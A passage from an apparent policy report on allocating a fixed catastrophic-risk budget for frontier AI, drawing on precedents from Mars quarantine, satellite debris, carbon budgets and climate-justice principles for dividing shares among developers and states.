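| The two Viking missions to Mars, from the American share | 200 in a million |

The 12% allocated to other states resembles the reserve for outsiders suggested for AI, although none of those states was then close to sending a spacecraft to Mars.

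NASA's Planetary Quarantine Officer divided the American share by mission type and the number of similar missions expected. Hall explains that the method generally favoured flybys and orbiters over landers. A flyby could often meet its limit with reliable guidance alone, while a lander needed expensive decontamination. Controllers also aimed spacecraft to miss the planet at first, then corrected the course in steps, so that a craft would fly past if they lost contact with it.

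The officer tracked the risk from past missions and sometimes changed the limits for later ones. The two Viking missions were first allowed a risk of 72 in a million each. After earlier Mariner missions to Mars succeeded, the officer raised the Vikings' combined share from 144 to 200 in a million, which was 45% of the total US allowance. The increase was reasonable if tracking data showed that the Mariners had been less likely to hit Mars than planners had assumed. But if the officer raised the share only because the Mariners had missed, NASA could regain risk allowance whenever a mission got lucky.

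### Why COSPAR dropped the numbers

NASA compared a mission's risk with its share by multiplying the number of microbes on board by the chance that each one survived the journey, reached the surface, escaped from the spacecraft and grew. Engineers could test most of these steps. In 22 test firings they injected bacteria into rocket engines and counted the survivors. They also fired tiny particles at contaminated spacecraft materials to imitate collisions with micrometeoroids.

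Scientists couldn't test whether microbes from Earth would grow on Mars. Estimates of the probability varied by up to ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978, according to the National Academies, which saw little scientific basis for any of them. The choice of estimate greatly changed a mission's calculated risk. The table below uses the Viking landers' surface limits of 300,000 bacterial spores before heat sterilisation and 30 afterwards. For simplicity, it assumes that every spore survives and escapes. Each mission's risk allocation was 100 in a million.

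| Assumed chance that a spore grows on Mars | Risk with 300,000 spores | Risk with 30 spores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (recommended in 1970) | Almost 100% | 3,000 in a million |
| 1 in 10 billion (upper limit set in 1978 for most of the surface) | 30 in a million | 0.003 in a million |

Even a sterilised lander would need further safety factors to stay within its share under the 1970 figure, while an unsterilised one would pass easily under the 1978 figure. The experts who chose the 1978 figure used Viking's findings from Mars but still relied on subjective judgement.

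NASA proposed a simpler system in 1982, and COSPAR adopted it two years later. It sorts missions into categories by destination and type, and sets requirements that engineers can check. For instance, a Mars lander without life-detection instruments may carry no more than 300,000 spores on its surfaces. In 1992, the National Research Council endorsed the change and said that estimating the potential for contaminating Mars was "difficult, if not impossible." The council also considered microbial growth there so unlikely that the main reason to keep spacecraft clean was now to protect later experiments from false results.

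The categories solved the measurement problem but removed the limit on the total, so the hundredth lander may carry as many spores as the first. Some numerical limits remain for orbiters. Unless an orbiter is clean enough to be allowed to crash, it must have a 99% chance of staying in orbit for 20 years and a 95% chance for 50 years. But these periods now start at each launch, so there is no longer a fixed period over which to add up the risk. The forecasts behind the original division had also proved far too high, since only a handful of landers had reached Mars by 1988.

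### Rivals and the incentive to comply

COSPAR could recommend the shares but couldn't enforce them. IDA, an American research organisation, notes that following COSPAR's policy is an accepted way for a state to meet its duties under the Outer Space Treaty, but that international law doesn't require it. NASA could hold back an American mission that exceeded its share, but no one could stop the Soviet Union from launching one that did.

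This weakness caused trouble soon after COSPAR's subcommittee proposed the total. In 1967, *Planetary Contamination II* compared planetary quarantine with the problem of fallout from nuclear tests, where one country's policy has to take account of what others do. It asked how many living microbes had already reached Mars and Venus, and how many more Soviet missions alone would bring over the next decade. It warned that the United States might pay for much more expensive missions without significantly reducing the chance of contamination. Sagan and colleagues were replying to this paper and another, both of which argued that COSPAR should abandon its standards.

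Caution still reduces the total risk when a rival is careless, and it becomes pointless only if someone else is nearly certain to contaminate Mars anyway. Suppose Soviet missions had a 10% chance of contaminating Mars. Cutting the independent American risk from 1% to 0.044% would lower the overall chance from 10.9% to about 10.04%, which is nine-tenths of the reduction it would achieve if the Soviet risk were zero.

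Steg and Cornell, in *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars*, modelled the information lost through failed missions as well as through contamination, and suggested that the quarantine rules might be too strict. A stricter limit can defeat the purpose of protecting the planet for science if sterilisation damages a spacecraft's instruments. An AI budget might likewise defeat its purpose if it delayed models that would help prevent catastrophes.

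### Falling satellites

Satellites raise the question of what counts as one source. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, uses a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance that debris from a satellite's re-entry injures or kills someone. The limit made sense when most operators had only a few satellites. A constellation of 10,000 satellites, each replaced after five years, would produce 2,000 re-entries a year. If every one were exactly at the limit, the expected toll would be

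2,000 × 0.0001 = 0.2 casualties a year,

or about one every five years from a single company.

In 2020, the FCC asked whether it should judge a constellation's casualty risk as a whole. Operators can answer that each satellite falls separately, and that a limit on a constellation's total risk would penalise one large company while allowing ten smaller ones to create the same danger between them. This is a fair objection to limiting constellations alone, but it also supports a limit on the industry's total.

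The parties also disagree about the risk from each satellite. In 2023, the FAA told Congress that by 2035 debris from large constellations could injure or kill 0.6 people a year. SpaceX, which runs the largest constellation, rejected the analysis and said its satellites burn up completely. If SpaceX is right, the total risk from thousands of re-entries is still near zero. But if a few heavy parts survive each re-entry, every satellite can meet its individual limit while the total risk grows with the fleet.

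### Which conditions hold for AI

Dividing a total risk worked best where regulators knew roughly how many sources there were, could measure how much each contributed, and had the power to refuse any of them.

| Case | Number of sources | Size of each contribution | Authority over all the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft failures | Assumed to be 100 | Calculated, with accident records as a check | Yes, for each aircraft design |
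| Radiation | Few near any one person | Measured or modelled doses | Yes, within a country |
| Pesticides | Known from licences | Doses converted to one unit | Yes, within the United States |
| Contamination of Mars | Forecast far too high | Unknown, because of one step | No |
| Falling satellites | Growing quickly | Disputed | Only within each licensing state |
| Frontier AI | Countable, but hard to forecast | No reliable estimate | No |

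The condition on the number of sources is the easiest for AI to meet. Aviation assumed a round number without counting, but a regulator that licenses models can do better. If it has budgeted for 200 models, it can refuse the 201st release or shrink the remaining allocations. It would have to count models that developers use only internally, and it would still need to reserve part of the budget for published models from outside its jurisdiction.

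Of these cases, Mars contamination is the closest to AI in how hard the risk is to measure, and AI risk is harder still. NASA could test nearly every step that leads to contamination, yet uncertainty about a single step made the calculated risk almost meaningless. Estimates of AI catastrophe contain several steps that uncertain, including whether a dangerous model would evade its safeguards and whether society could contain the damage. Aviation's separate analyses of shared causes of failure are a further warning. The FAA tells manufacturers that failures they assume to be independent may not be, and asks them to study events such as fires and bursting tyres that could disable several systems at once.

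An AI regulator would therefore probably do what COSPAR did in 1984 and replace probabilities with conditions that inspectors can check, such as test results and security measures. Company policies based on capability thresholds already work this way. COSPAR lost track of the total risk when it made this change. The regulator could avoid that by recording how many releases each standard assumes, and tightening the standard if developers are on course to exceed that number.

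Within a country, one agency could license every frontier model, as the EPA licenses pesticides. The Mars agreement is the only one of these precedents that split a total among rival countries. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted equal shares on paper during the Cold War, and the agreement remained official policy from the 1960s until 1984. But neither country gained a military or commercial advantage by carrying extra microbes to Mars, and some American scientists still wanted to drop the limits once they suspected that Soviet missions had made them futile. States that expect power and profit from AI would have a much stronger reason to exceed their shares, so an agreement between them would need a way to verify what each side was doing.

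## The carbon budget compared with an AI risk budget

A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a chosen limit. Nearly every country already shares this one global total, which scientists recalculate every year. It is the obvious template for an AI risk budget, but AI lacks some of the features that make a carbon budget work.

### How the carbon budget works

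Warming from carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, so each temperature limit implies a total. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, estimate that every 1,000 billion tonnes cause about 0.45°C of warming. Human activity had warmed the planet by an average of 1.24°C over 2016 to 2025, compared with 1850 to 1900, and they expect other gases and particles to add 0.10°C. For a limit of 1.5°C, that leaves

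(1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10) ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 360 billion tonnes,

counted from the middle of that decade. People had emitted 213 billion of these tonnes by the end of 2025, and feedbacks such as thawing permafrost take up another 7 billion. Forster and colleagues put the remaining budget at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, for a 50% chance of staying within 1.5°C. (The rounded figures here give about 140.) At the 2025 rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, it would last just over three years. For an 83% chance the budget was only 30 billion tonnes, according to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), and would run out during 2026.

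The Global Carbon Project, a research network, arrived at a different estimate of 170 billion tonnes for the same starting date. In November 2026, its *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) gave a new figure of 150 billion. Revising the estimate of past warming by just 0.1°C would shift the budget by about 220 billion tonnes, more than all that is left.

The budget can therefore change for reasons other than emissions. It has shrunk by 370 billion tonnes since the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, estimated it for the start of 2020. Emissions account for about 250 billion of that, and most of the rest comes from new estimates, chiefly of how much warming will appear as countries clean up air pollution that reflects sunlight. During 2025, the budget stayed at 130 billion tonnes although people emitted about 42 billion, because human-caused warming rose less than expected. An AI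 regulator that revised its risk estimates would likewise need to publish how much of each change in the budget came from new estimates and how much from the risks developers took. Otherwise developers could mistake a more optimistic estimate for a sign that they had taken less risk.

### Whether AI risk can be counted in tonnes

Researchers can estimate emissions fairly closely. Forster and colleagues give an uncertainty of 8% for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, though 70% for that from land use, such as deforestation. Researchers also revise past estimates. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that the latest estimates of historical fossil emissions are about 0.3 billion tonnes a year higher than the previous edition's.

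Catastrophic AI risk has to be inferred. A regulator can count models or computing power about as well as it can count tonnes of carbon dioxide, but it has no equivalent of the 0.45°C figure used to convert tonnes into warming. If it knows only that the average model's risk is between 0.5 and 50 in a million, the example's 0.1% budget could cover anywhere from 20 to 2,000 models. That is a hundredfold range, whereas raising the chance of staying within the temperature limit from 50% to 83% shrinks the carbon budget by a factor of about four.

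A tonne of carbon dioxide also causes about the same warming wherever people emit it and whatever others have emitted before. The risk that an AI release adds, however, depends on which models are already available. In the earlier example of marginal risk, a model with an absolute risk of 20 in a million added only 1 in a million, because a rival already sold an equally capable model. If the two developers had released in the opposite order, the total risk would have been the same, but the rival's model would have added 1 in a million and this model 20 in a million.

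Climate policy has a milder form of this problem because the carbon dioxide budget depends on emissions of other gases. The budget assumes that methane emissions fall by about half between 2020 and 2050, along with cuts in other pollutants. Forster and colleagues estimate that it could be around 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller depending on how well these cuts succeed. The amount of carbon dioxide that a coal-burning country can emit within the budget therefore depends on how much others cut methane from cattle and gas leaks, much as the risk that members of an AI agreement can take depends on the models that outsiders publish.

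### What persists and what can be undone

Scientists must subtract past emissions from the carbon budget because those emissions still warm the planet. A risk that society has survived has no such lasting effect, so counting it against an AI risk budget is a commitment rather than a physical necessity, as the bygones problem showed.

Published weights are the closest equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide, because they remain in the world after release. They are worse in one respect, because they keep adding risk even after developers stop releasing new models. The central estimate of the carbon budget includes no further warming from carbon dioxide once emissions stop, although Forster and colleagues treat this as uncertain.

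The expected harm from exceeding either budget grows gradually, even though a catastrophe, unlike warming, either happens or does not. Exceeding the carbon budget by a tenth would add about 0.006°C of warming, and exceeding the AI budget by a tenth would raise the chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.11%. Governments can measure when warming has reached 1.4°C and react before it reaches 1.5°C, but the world would probably look the same whether the AI industry had used 50% or 300% of its risk budget. Incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face give only a rough warning.

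Some climate damage is not gradual either. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) warns that each fraction of a degree raises the risk of irreversible changes in ice sheets and ocean circulation. For these dangers, a steadily rising temperature is also a poor guide to how close the worst outcome is.

People can remove some carbon dioxide from the air, for example by planting forests. The nearest equivalent for AI is defensive work, such as repairing software flaws or detecting outbreaks early. Capturing a tonne of carbon dioxide cancels a tonne of emissions regardless of how much others emit, but the amount of risk a defence removes depends on how much risk there is. A defence that stops half of all attacks removes 50 in a million a year if the industry's misuse risk is 100 in a million, and 150 if it is 300. A second defence that stops half of the remaining attacks removes only half as much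 as the first. A regulator therefore can't assign a defence a fixed credit, and would have to recalculate its value whenever other risks or defences changed.

Removal can also make up for earlier emissions, at least when the excess is small. Forster and colleagues note that for larger excesses, some models show that removing a tonne no longer fully reverses the effect of emitting one. Defences, by contrast, reduce only future risk, and only from the dangers they address. Repairing software flaws, for example, would do little against a biological attack.

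Climate policy shows the risk of counting on removal in advance. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), which covers UNEP's latest report, puts the amount people would have to remove this century to bring warming back to 1.5°C at about 320 billion tonnes. According to the Global Carbon Project, new removal methods, which exclude forests, currently offset less than 30 minutes of a year's fossil emissions. That is about 2 million tonnes a year, and at that rate removing 320 billion tonnes would take well over 100,000 years. New forests absorb far more, but only about half of what permanent deforestation releases. A regulator that let developers exceed their allocations in return for promised defences would be taking a similar risk. It should give credit for a defence only after tests show that it works.

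### What a fixed total makes visible

With a fixed total, even rough estimates show how delay shortens the time left for reductions. If E is the amount used per year and B is the budget left, a straight-line reduction to zero must take no more than 2B ÷ E years to stay within the budget. The table applies this to the 130 billion tonnes and to the earlier case in which every AI model passed its test but the industry used 300 in a million of its risk budget each year.

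| Delay before cuts begin | Carbon budget left (billion tonnes) | Time left to reach zero | AI risk budget left | Time left to reach zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 6.2 years | 1,000 in a million | 6.7 years |
| One year | 88 | 4.2 years | 700 in a million | 4.7 years |
| Two years | 46 | 2.2 years | 400 in a million | 2.7 years |
| Three years | 4 | 10 weeks | 100 in a million | 8 months |

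Each year of delay in cutting emissions shortens the time available for the cuts by two years. A rule that judges AI models one at a time would hide the same effect in an AI risk budget.

The total also makes each actor's claim compete with everyone else's. If one of the five developers wants 400 in a million over the decade instead of 200, the other four must give up 50 each or the public must accept more risk. Developers have to give way only if the total is fixed, and principles of fair shares can then help decide which of them should.

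### The gap between pledges and the budget

A published total also lets anyone add up separate promises and compare the sum with the limit. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries aim to keep warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C, but each country sets its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it. UNEP compares the pledges with the goal every year. *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), Desdemona Despair's repost of UNEP's summary, gives the latest comparison, which covers all greenhouse gases.

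| Cut in emissions from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for the lowest path UNEP still considers possible | 18% | 45% |
| Expected if countries fully carry out their new pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |

The pledges would deliver between a quarter and a third of the cuts needed by 2035. Even the lowest path lets warming peak at 1.7°C to 1.8°C before it falls, because UNEP concluded that warming could no longer be kept near 1.5°C throughout. "We procrastinated, and now we are saying this window has closed," said UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, according to National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*.

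The limit has changed even though it is published. UNEP's old path assumed emissions cuts from 2020, while its new one starts them from 2025 and accepts a larger overshoot. The gap in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes against the new path and would have been 25 billion against the old one. None of the 9 billion tonne difference comes from cutting emissions, but UNEP published both figures, so readers can see the effect of changing the path.

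Countries can also leave the Paris Agreement. The gap between pledges and current policies appeared to narrow in 2026, but Mail & Guardian attributes this largely to the American withdrawal. UNEP replaced the American pledge with projections from current American policies, so the gap appeared smaller even though a major emitter had abandoned its pledge. Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025) reported that UNEP's projection of warming under fully implemented pledges had improved to between 2.3°C and 2.5°C in 2025, with a change of method accounting for 0.1°C of the improvement. By 2026 the projection was back at 2.6°C, which NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) attributes to the American withdrawal and upward revisions to past emissions.

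The pledges may still have helped. Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, which reprints a 2025 UNEP statement, says that projected warming has fallen from between 3°C and 3.5°C when countries adopted the agreement to 2.8°C under current policies. Carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before. Solar and wind power also spread faster than the most optimistic forecasts, so the pledges don't explain all of the improvement, though UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. Real progress seems possible with a published total and no enforcement, but this approach has not kept the world within the limit.

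Such a gap can't yet be measured for AI, because developers don't state numerical limits that could be added up. A regulator could change this, even without the power to enforce a budget, by asking each developer for the highest yearly risk it would accept and publishing the sum. If the five answers were 20, 20, 40, 60 and 160 in a million, the total would be 300 in a million, three times the industry's yearly limit, and each developer would have to explain its figure in public.

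Developers' risk reports would be much harder to check than climate pledges. Countries' own inventories for 2023 add up to 45.7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, while Forster and colleagues calculate 56.3 billion. Most of the difference arises because countries count the extra plant growth that carbon dioxide stimulates on managed land as a reduction in their emissions. Outsiders can find such discrepancies with independent data, and atmospheric measurements suggest that inventories tend to understate methane. No comparable measurement could reveal that a developer reporting a risk of 20 in a million is running a risk of 60 in a million. The developer could close its part of the gap by lowering its estimate and changing nothing else. An unenforced AI total would therefore probably achieve less than the climate one, unless outside assessors made the estimates or developers pledged things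 that inspectors can count, such as the number of releases and the safeguards on each.

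## Principles for dividing a budget among developers and states

Claimants to a fixed total must compete for shares, and philosophers have argued since the early 1990s about how to divide emissions. An essay in the Mary Robinson Foundation's *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015) concludes that people should share the carbon budget fairly because emissions are zero-sum. Philosophers disagree about what fairness requires. In 1993 Henry Shue argued that subsistence emissions, such as those from cooking and heating, should take priority over luxury emissions. Many others want equal emission rights for every person, a view that Caney's *Just Emissions* (2012) examines and rejects.

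Caney argues that justice concerns everything people receive, including income and health care, so we should not divide emission rights by themselves. By the same reasoning, a state with a small share of the AI risk budget could receive money or cheap access to models to make up for it.

### Four claimants

Suppose a regulator has to divide the example's ten-year risk budget of 1,000 in a million (0.1%) among three developers and a state with no developer of its own. The leading developer and its safety-focused rival are based in the same country. All the numbers are invented.

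| | Leader | Rival | Late entrant | State with no developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from its past models | 280 in a million | 100 in a million | 20 in a million | None |
| Population | 300 million, shared with the rival | 300 million, shared with the leader | 200 million | 500 million |
| Benefit it forecasts from its new models | $5 trillion | $3 trillion | $2 trillion | None |
| Risk it would create without a limit | 1,200 in a million | 500 in a million | 700 in a million | None |

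Several of the principles give each claimant a share in proportion to some weight:

share = total budget × claimant's weight ÷ sum of all the weights.

They differ in what they use as the weight.

### Equal shares per developer

If every developer has the same weight, each of the three receives 333 in a million and the fourth claimant receives nothing. The rule is simple and needs no forecasts or estimates of past risk, so developers have little to dispute.

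But a company can gain by splitting in two. In the running example, each of the five developers has 200 in a million. If one of them becomes two companies, there are six shares of 167, and its owners hold two of them, or 333 in a million. A regulator could count companies with the same owners as one, but it would then have to decide how to treat partnerships, licences and minority investments.

Caney distinguishes those who hold a right for their own sake from those who hold one only as a means of protecting somebody else's. This suggests a deeper objection to giving companies equal shares. A company belongs at most to the second group. Nobody suffers an injustice because one country has two developers and another has one, so equality between companies has little moral weight.

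### Shares by past activity

Grandfathering gives each developer a share in proportion to its past activity. If past risk is the measure, the leader gets 700 in a million, the rival 250 and the entrant 50. The best argument for this is that a sudden cut would waste the investments of a developer with millions of customers, while an entrant would mostly give up plans. Grandfathering also helps to keep powerful claimants in an agreement, and both the Kyoto Protocol and the European Union's emissions trading scheme used it to a significant extent.

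The strongest objection to dividing the budget by past risk is that it rewards recklessness. Suppose the rival released as many models as the leader but spent more on safeguards. If it had been as careless as the leader, its past risk would have been 280 and its share would have been 483 instead of 250. Developers who expect such a rule also have a reason to take more risk before it starts. Counting past models instead of past risk would remove the reward for carelessness but would still reward developers for rushing to release models.

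An essay from E-International Relations, an academic website, discusses both grandfathering and historical responsibility, which gives a smaller share to those who have already used more. If the three developers' totals of past and future risk had to be equal, the leader would get 187 in a million, the rival 367 and the entrant 447. The case for counting past risk against developers is weaker than the case for counting past emissions against countries, because past emissions still warm the planet.

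Caney also describes a compromise in which heavy emitters start with larger shares, which gradually move towards equality. If the leader's share of each year's limit fell steadily from 70% to a third over the decade, the leader would receive about 517 in a million in total.

### Equal shares per person

Under this principle, each state receives a share proportional to its population and holds it on behalf of its people. The state with no developer gets 500 in a million, the entrant's country gets 200, and the country that hosts the leader and the rival gets 300, or 150 for each company if that country divides its share equally. The argument is that everybody bears the risk and has an equal claim to decide how to use the total.

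Caney's objections to equal emission rights partly apply to dividing a risk budget. He argues that people have unequal needs, since some live in cold places or depend on medical equipment, so equal rights to emit don't make them equally well off. He also answers the argument that emission rights should be equal because the atmosphere belongs to everyone. Deep-sea minerals, fish and satellite orbits arguably belong to everyone too, so anyone who accepts this argument should want equal shares of the combined value of all these resources. Someone with fewer emission rights could then have more of something else.

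Unequal needs matter for AI as well, since a country with few doctors may gain more from a medical model than a country with many. A regulator could follow Shue by setting aside part of the budget for models that meet basic needs, then dividing the rest equally. Caney notes that the philosopher Steve Vanderheiden proposes this order for emissions. But the same general-purpose model may design medicines and write advertisements, so the regulator could rarely tell which part of the budget to count the model's risk against.

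Almost everyone can use an emission right, but few people could ever use a permit to create catastrophic risk. The permit is valuable to everyone else only because they can sell it or keep it from being used. An equal share per person is therefore closer to a vote and a claim to payment than to a ration of something people need.

### Shares by expected benefit

A society that accepts some risk for AI's benefits has a reason to allow that risk where it brings the most benefit. Dividing the budget in proportion to the forecasts would give the leader 500 in a million, the rival 300 in a million and the entrant 200 in a million.

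Each claimant knows its own plans best and can gain a larger share by exaggerating them. If the entrant doubles its forecast to $4 trillion and the others stay honest, its share rises from 200 to 333, while the leader's falls to 417 and the rival's to 250. Existing company policy has a similar weakness, since Anthropic says its Risk Reports will reflect its own reasoning about whether a model's benefits to the world justify the risks. A regulator could penalise forecasts that turn out too high, but only after the developer had used its larger share.

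### Shares by the cost of reducing risk

This principle sets the shares so that everyone together meets the ceiling at the lowest total cost, including the profits developers lose by withholding models. With those shares, removing one more unit of risk costs every developer the same. If it cost the leader $50 million and the rival $100 million, the leader could remove one more unit and the rival one fewer, which would save $50 million without changing the total risk.

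Without a limit, the three developers would create a combined risk of 2,400 in a million, so they must remove 1,400 to meet the budget of 1,000. Suppose the first 1 in a million costs very little to remove, and the cost of each further one rises by $0.1 million for the leader, $0.2 million for the entrant and $0.4 million for the rival, which has already made the easy improvements. The cheapest solution is for the leader to remove 800, the entrant 400 and the rival 200, because removing another 1 in a million would then cost each of them $80 million. This leaves the leader with a 400 share of the budget and the other two with 300 each. The total cost is about $56 billion, compared with $67 billion if the regulator grandfathers shares based on past risk.

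A developer can exploit this rule by claiming that safety is expensive. Even honest developers have less reason to look for cheaper safeguards, because finding one will reduce their share next time.

### Auction

In an auction, the regulator sells the budget in small permits. Bidders reveal what the permits are worth to them, so nobody has to estimate benefits or costs, and the public receives the revenue. If all three developers can borrow freely, each buys permits until removing another unit of risk is cheaper than buying a permit for it. The result is the same 400, 300 and 300, at $80 million per 1 in a million. An average model's allocation of 5 in a million would cost $400 million.

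But bids also depend on what each company can afford. If the entrant can raise only $3 billion, the price settles at $60 million. The leader then buys 600 permits, the rival 350 and the entrant 50, even though further permits would have been worth more than twice the price to the entrant. Bids reflect private profit too, so a company selling advertisements could outbid one developing vaccines. A rich developer might even keep a competitor out by buying permits it doesn't need.

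### Who would reject each allocation

| Principle | Leader | Rival | Entrant | State with no developer | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per developer | 333 | 333 | 333 | 0 | Leader, state |
| Past risk | 700 | 250 | 50 | 0 | Rival, entrant, state |
| Equal per person | 150 | 150 | 200 | 500 | Leader, rival |
| Forecast benefit | 500 | 300 | 200 | 0 | Entrant, state |
| Lowest total cost | 400 | 300 | 300 | 0 | Leader, state |
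| Auction, if the entrant can't borrow | 600 | 350 | 50 | 0, plus any share of the revenue | Entrant |

All shares are expressed per million over the decade. The leader's share varies almost fivefold, although the total stays the same. The leader would also object to paying $36 billion for permits that it would get free under grandfathering.

The regulator can combine principles. Caney supports emissions trading and points out that a fair distribution of permits is different from a fair distribution of emissions. A regulator could likewise give out risk permits per person and let states and companies trade them. If everyone can borrow, the developers end up using 400, 300 and 300, the cheapest arrangement, but they have to buy 500 of these permits from the state with no developer for $40 billion. This option meets the most objections of those considered here, because the people who bear the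 risk are paid and the developers for whom avoiding risk costs the most can still take it. The leader would probably object, since it would start with the smallest share it gets in any row of the table.

Any of these divisions could fail if a powerful state resisted it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a treaty between China and the NATO countries that caps the computing power used to train a model. He argues that states are more likely to break such a treaty if it leaves them too little sovereignty, and proposes letting them withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about as long. A state unhappy with its share could therefore be building towards its own limit soon after announcing its withdrawal.

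### What recent proposals would divide

The most detailed recent plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, which recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the plan, existing companies would keep training models in monitored data centres, under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same time and rate. The plan thus treats the two states equally, regardless of their populations or past activity. According to the post, China is likely to agree partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. The leader in the four-party case would object to equal treatment because a tie would remove its lead.

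*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) proposes that the state auction permits to build computing power and robots, let owners trade the permits, and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. Companies would find this charge harder to evade than a tax because they would have to pay before building, but a small group would still own the machines. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes tradable allowances for the computing power that companies use to run models for consumers, excluding training. Both schemes divide something inspectors can count, but neither limits the probability of catastrophe, since two developers with the same number of chips can create very different risks.

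### Consent and compensation

In the four-party case, half the people live in a state with no developer. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, a 0.1% chance of one amounts to 500,000 expected deaths in that state. The leader's fellow citizens face the same danger, but they can vote for a government that regulates the leader. People in the other state can't, so they have a stronger complaint if nobody consults them.

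In September 2026, 20 countries and the European Union called for safety tests before release, access for independent evaluators and work towards a possible new international institution, according to The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*. Kenya and Singapore signed, but the United States and China did not. allAfrica's *The World Needs a 'Global Ai Cop' Before It Is Too Late*, an opinion piece from Liberia, also argues for a global body to oversee AI.

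Requiring every state's consent would give each one a veto. A vote avoids this, but its fairness depends on how states' votes are weighted. The plan in *AI 2040* would make other countries observers with little real voting power. In return for following the rules, they would get data centres, access to the models and part of the wealth. *Introducing Plan A* calls including them "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. This makes a state's claim to be consulted depend on its ability to cause trouble. The plan would also let a majority of nations decide which training practices are unsafe, with votes weighted by bargaining power. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects to this weighted vote as a channel for well-informed force.

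Compensation is easier to arrange than consent, but it has to be paid before any catastrophe. Caney sees compensation for climate damage as the option left when people have neither cut emissions enough nor adapted in time, but an extinction would leave nobody to pay. The $60 billion from the auction would give each of the billion people in the example $60. Someone who accepted this as full payment for a 0.1% chance of death would be valuing their life at $60,000. The models' benefits might make up the difference, provided they reach people in states with no developer.

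A windfall clause, under which a developer promises to donate a large part of any extreme profits, would pay much more if AI succeeds. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) found in a simple model that such pledges can also make competition safer, because firms invest more in safety when they are less concerned about a rival winning. But the clause pays nothing to people harmed before the profits arrive.

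Money alone also leaves the decision with the developers. Dividing tradable permits among states by population would change that, because the state with no developer could refuse to sell. If it kept all its permits, it would cut the permitted risk from 1,000 to 500 in a million, but it could not block the whole agreement. Its government might still sell the permits and keep the money, so people there would need some control over the sale.

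### One project that holds the whole budget

Governments could avoid dividing the budget by licensing a single developer or building a shared international project. In the running example, one project releasing four models a year would release 40 in a decade instead of 200. If each model still carried a risk of 5 in a million, the total risk would fall from 1,000 to 200 in a million. But if the project used the whole budget, each model could carry a risk of 25 in a million, and the public would be no safer.

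The project would also lose the independent checks that competitors provide. With several developers, one company's researchers can catch a flaw that another's missed, and staff who raise a concern can find work elsewhere. If losing these checks made each model more than five times as risky, 40 models would together be more dangerous than 200.

An international version has some support. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a January 2026 proposal, would give one project a monopoly on AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and design the project so that the leading country could not become a dictatorship. Countries outside the project would also benefit, partly for fairness and partly to give them less reason to steal the models or race. Finke considers a single global project as a way out of a treaty that limits AI, but warns that the project could outgrow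 any of the states that signed.

Earlier work by the same organisation was less favourable. Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, expected a single project to offer thieves fewer points of attack and to reduce racing between Western companies, though China might speed up in response. They guessed that centralisation would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they were very unsure. If a permanent dictatorship counts as a catastrophe, a 1% chance that the project's leaders seize power would be ten times the entire 0.1% budget.

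Who runs the project affects this danger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares development by companies, by a national project, and by a project the United States leads with its allies. It suggests that a national project may be the most secure but could be misused against democracy at home. An allied project would be more legitimate if several democratic governments formed it, and its security would fall between that of the companies and the national project. It would still leave out most of the people who bear the risk.

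*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes another way to avoid dividing the budget. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances in AI while people kept using today's applications, so there would be no budget for new frontier models. States would still have to divide the burden of the halt, which would fall mostly on the countries with the leading developers.

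A single agency could also hold the budget while several companies build the models, as the American pesticide regulator does with its risk cup. This keeps the independent checks and doesn't put one organisation in control of every frontier model. But the agency would have to decide which company may use the next 5 in a million of risk. If it simply approved models in the order they arrived, the fastest developers would use most of the budget, and companies would have another reason to race.

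## Attributing shares of a risk that several developers produce together

An agency that holds one budget for several developers also has to record how much of it each has used. This is easy if their risks are separate. But developers can endanger the public through the same weakness, or through models that do harm only when someone uses them together, and then their individual risks don't add up to the total.

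Suppose two developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, an invented figure large enough to make the effects visible. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Without one of the developers it would be 10%, so each one's marginal risk, given the other, is 9%. The marginal risks add up to 18%, slightly less than the total, while the absolute risks of 10% each add up to 20%, slightly more.

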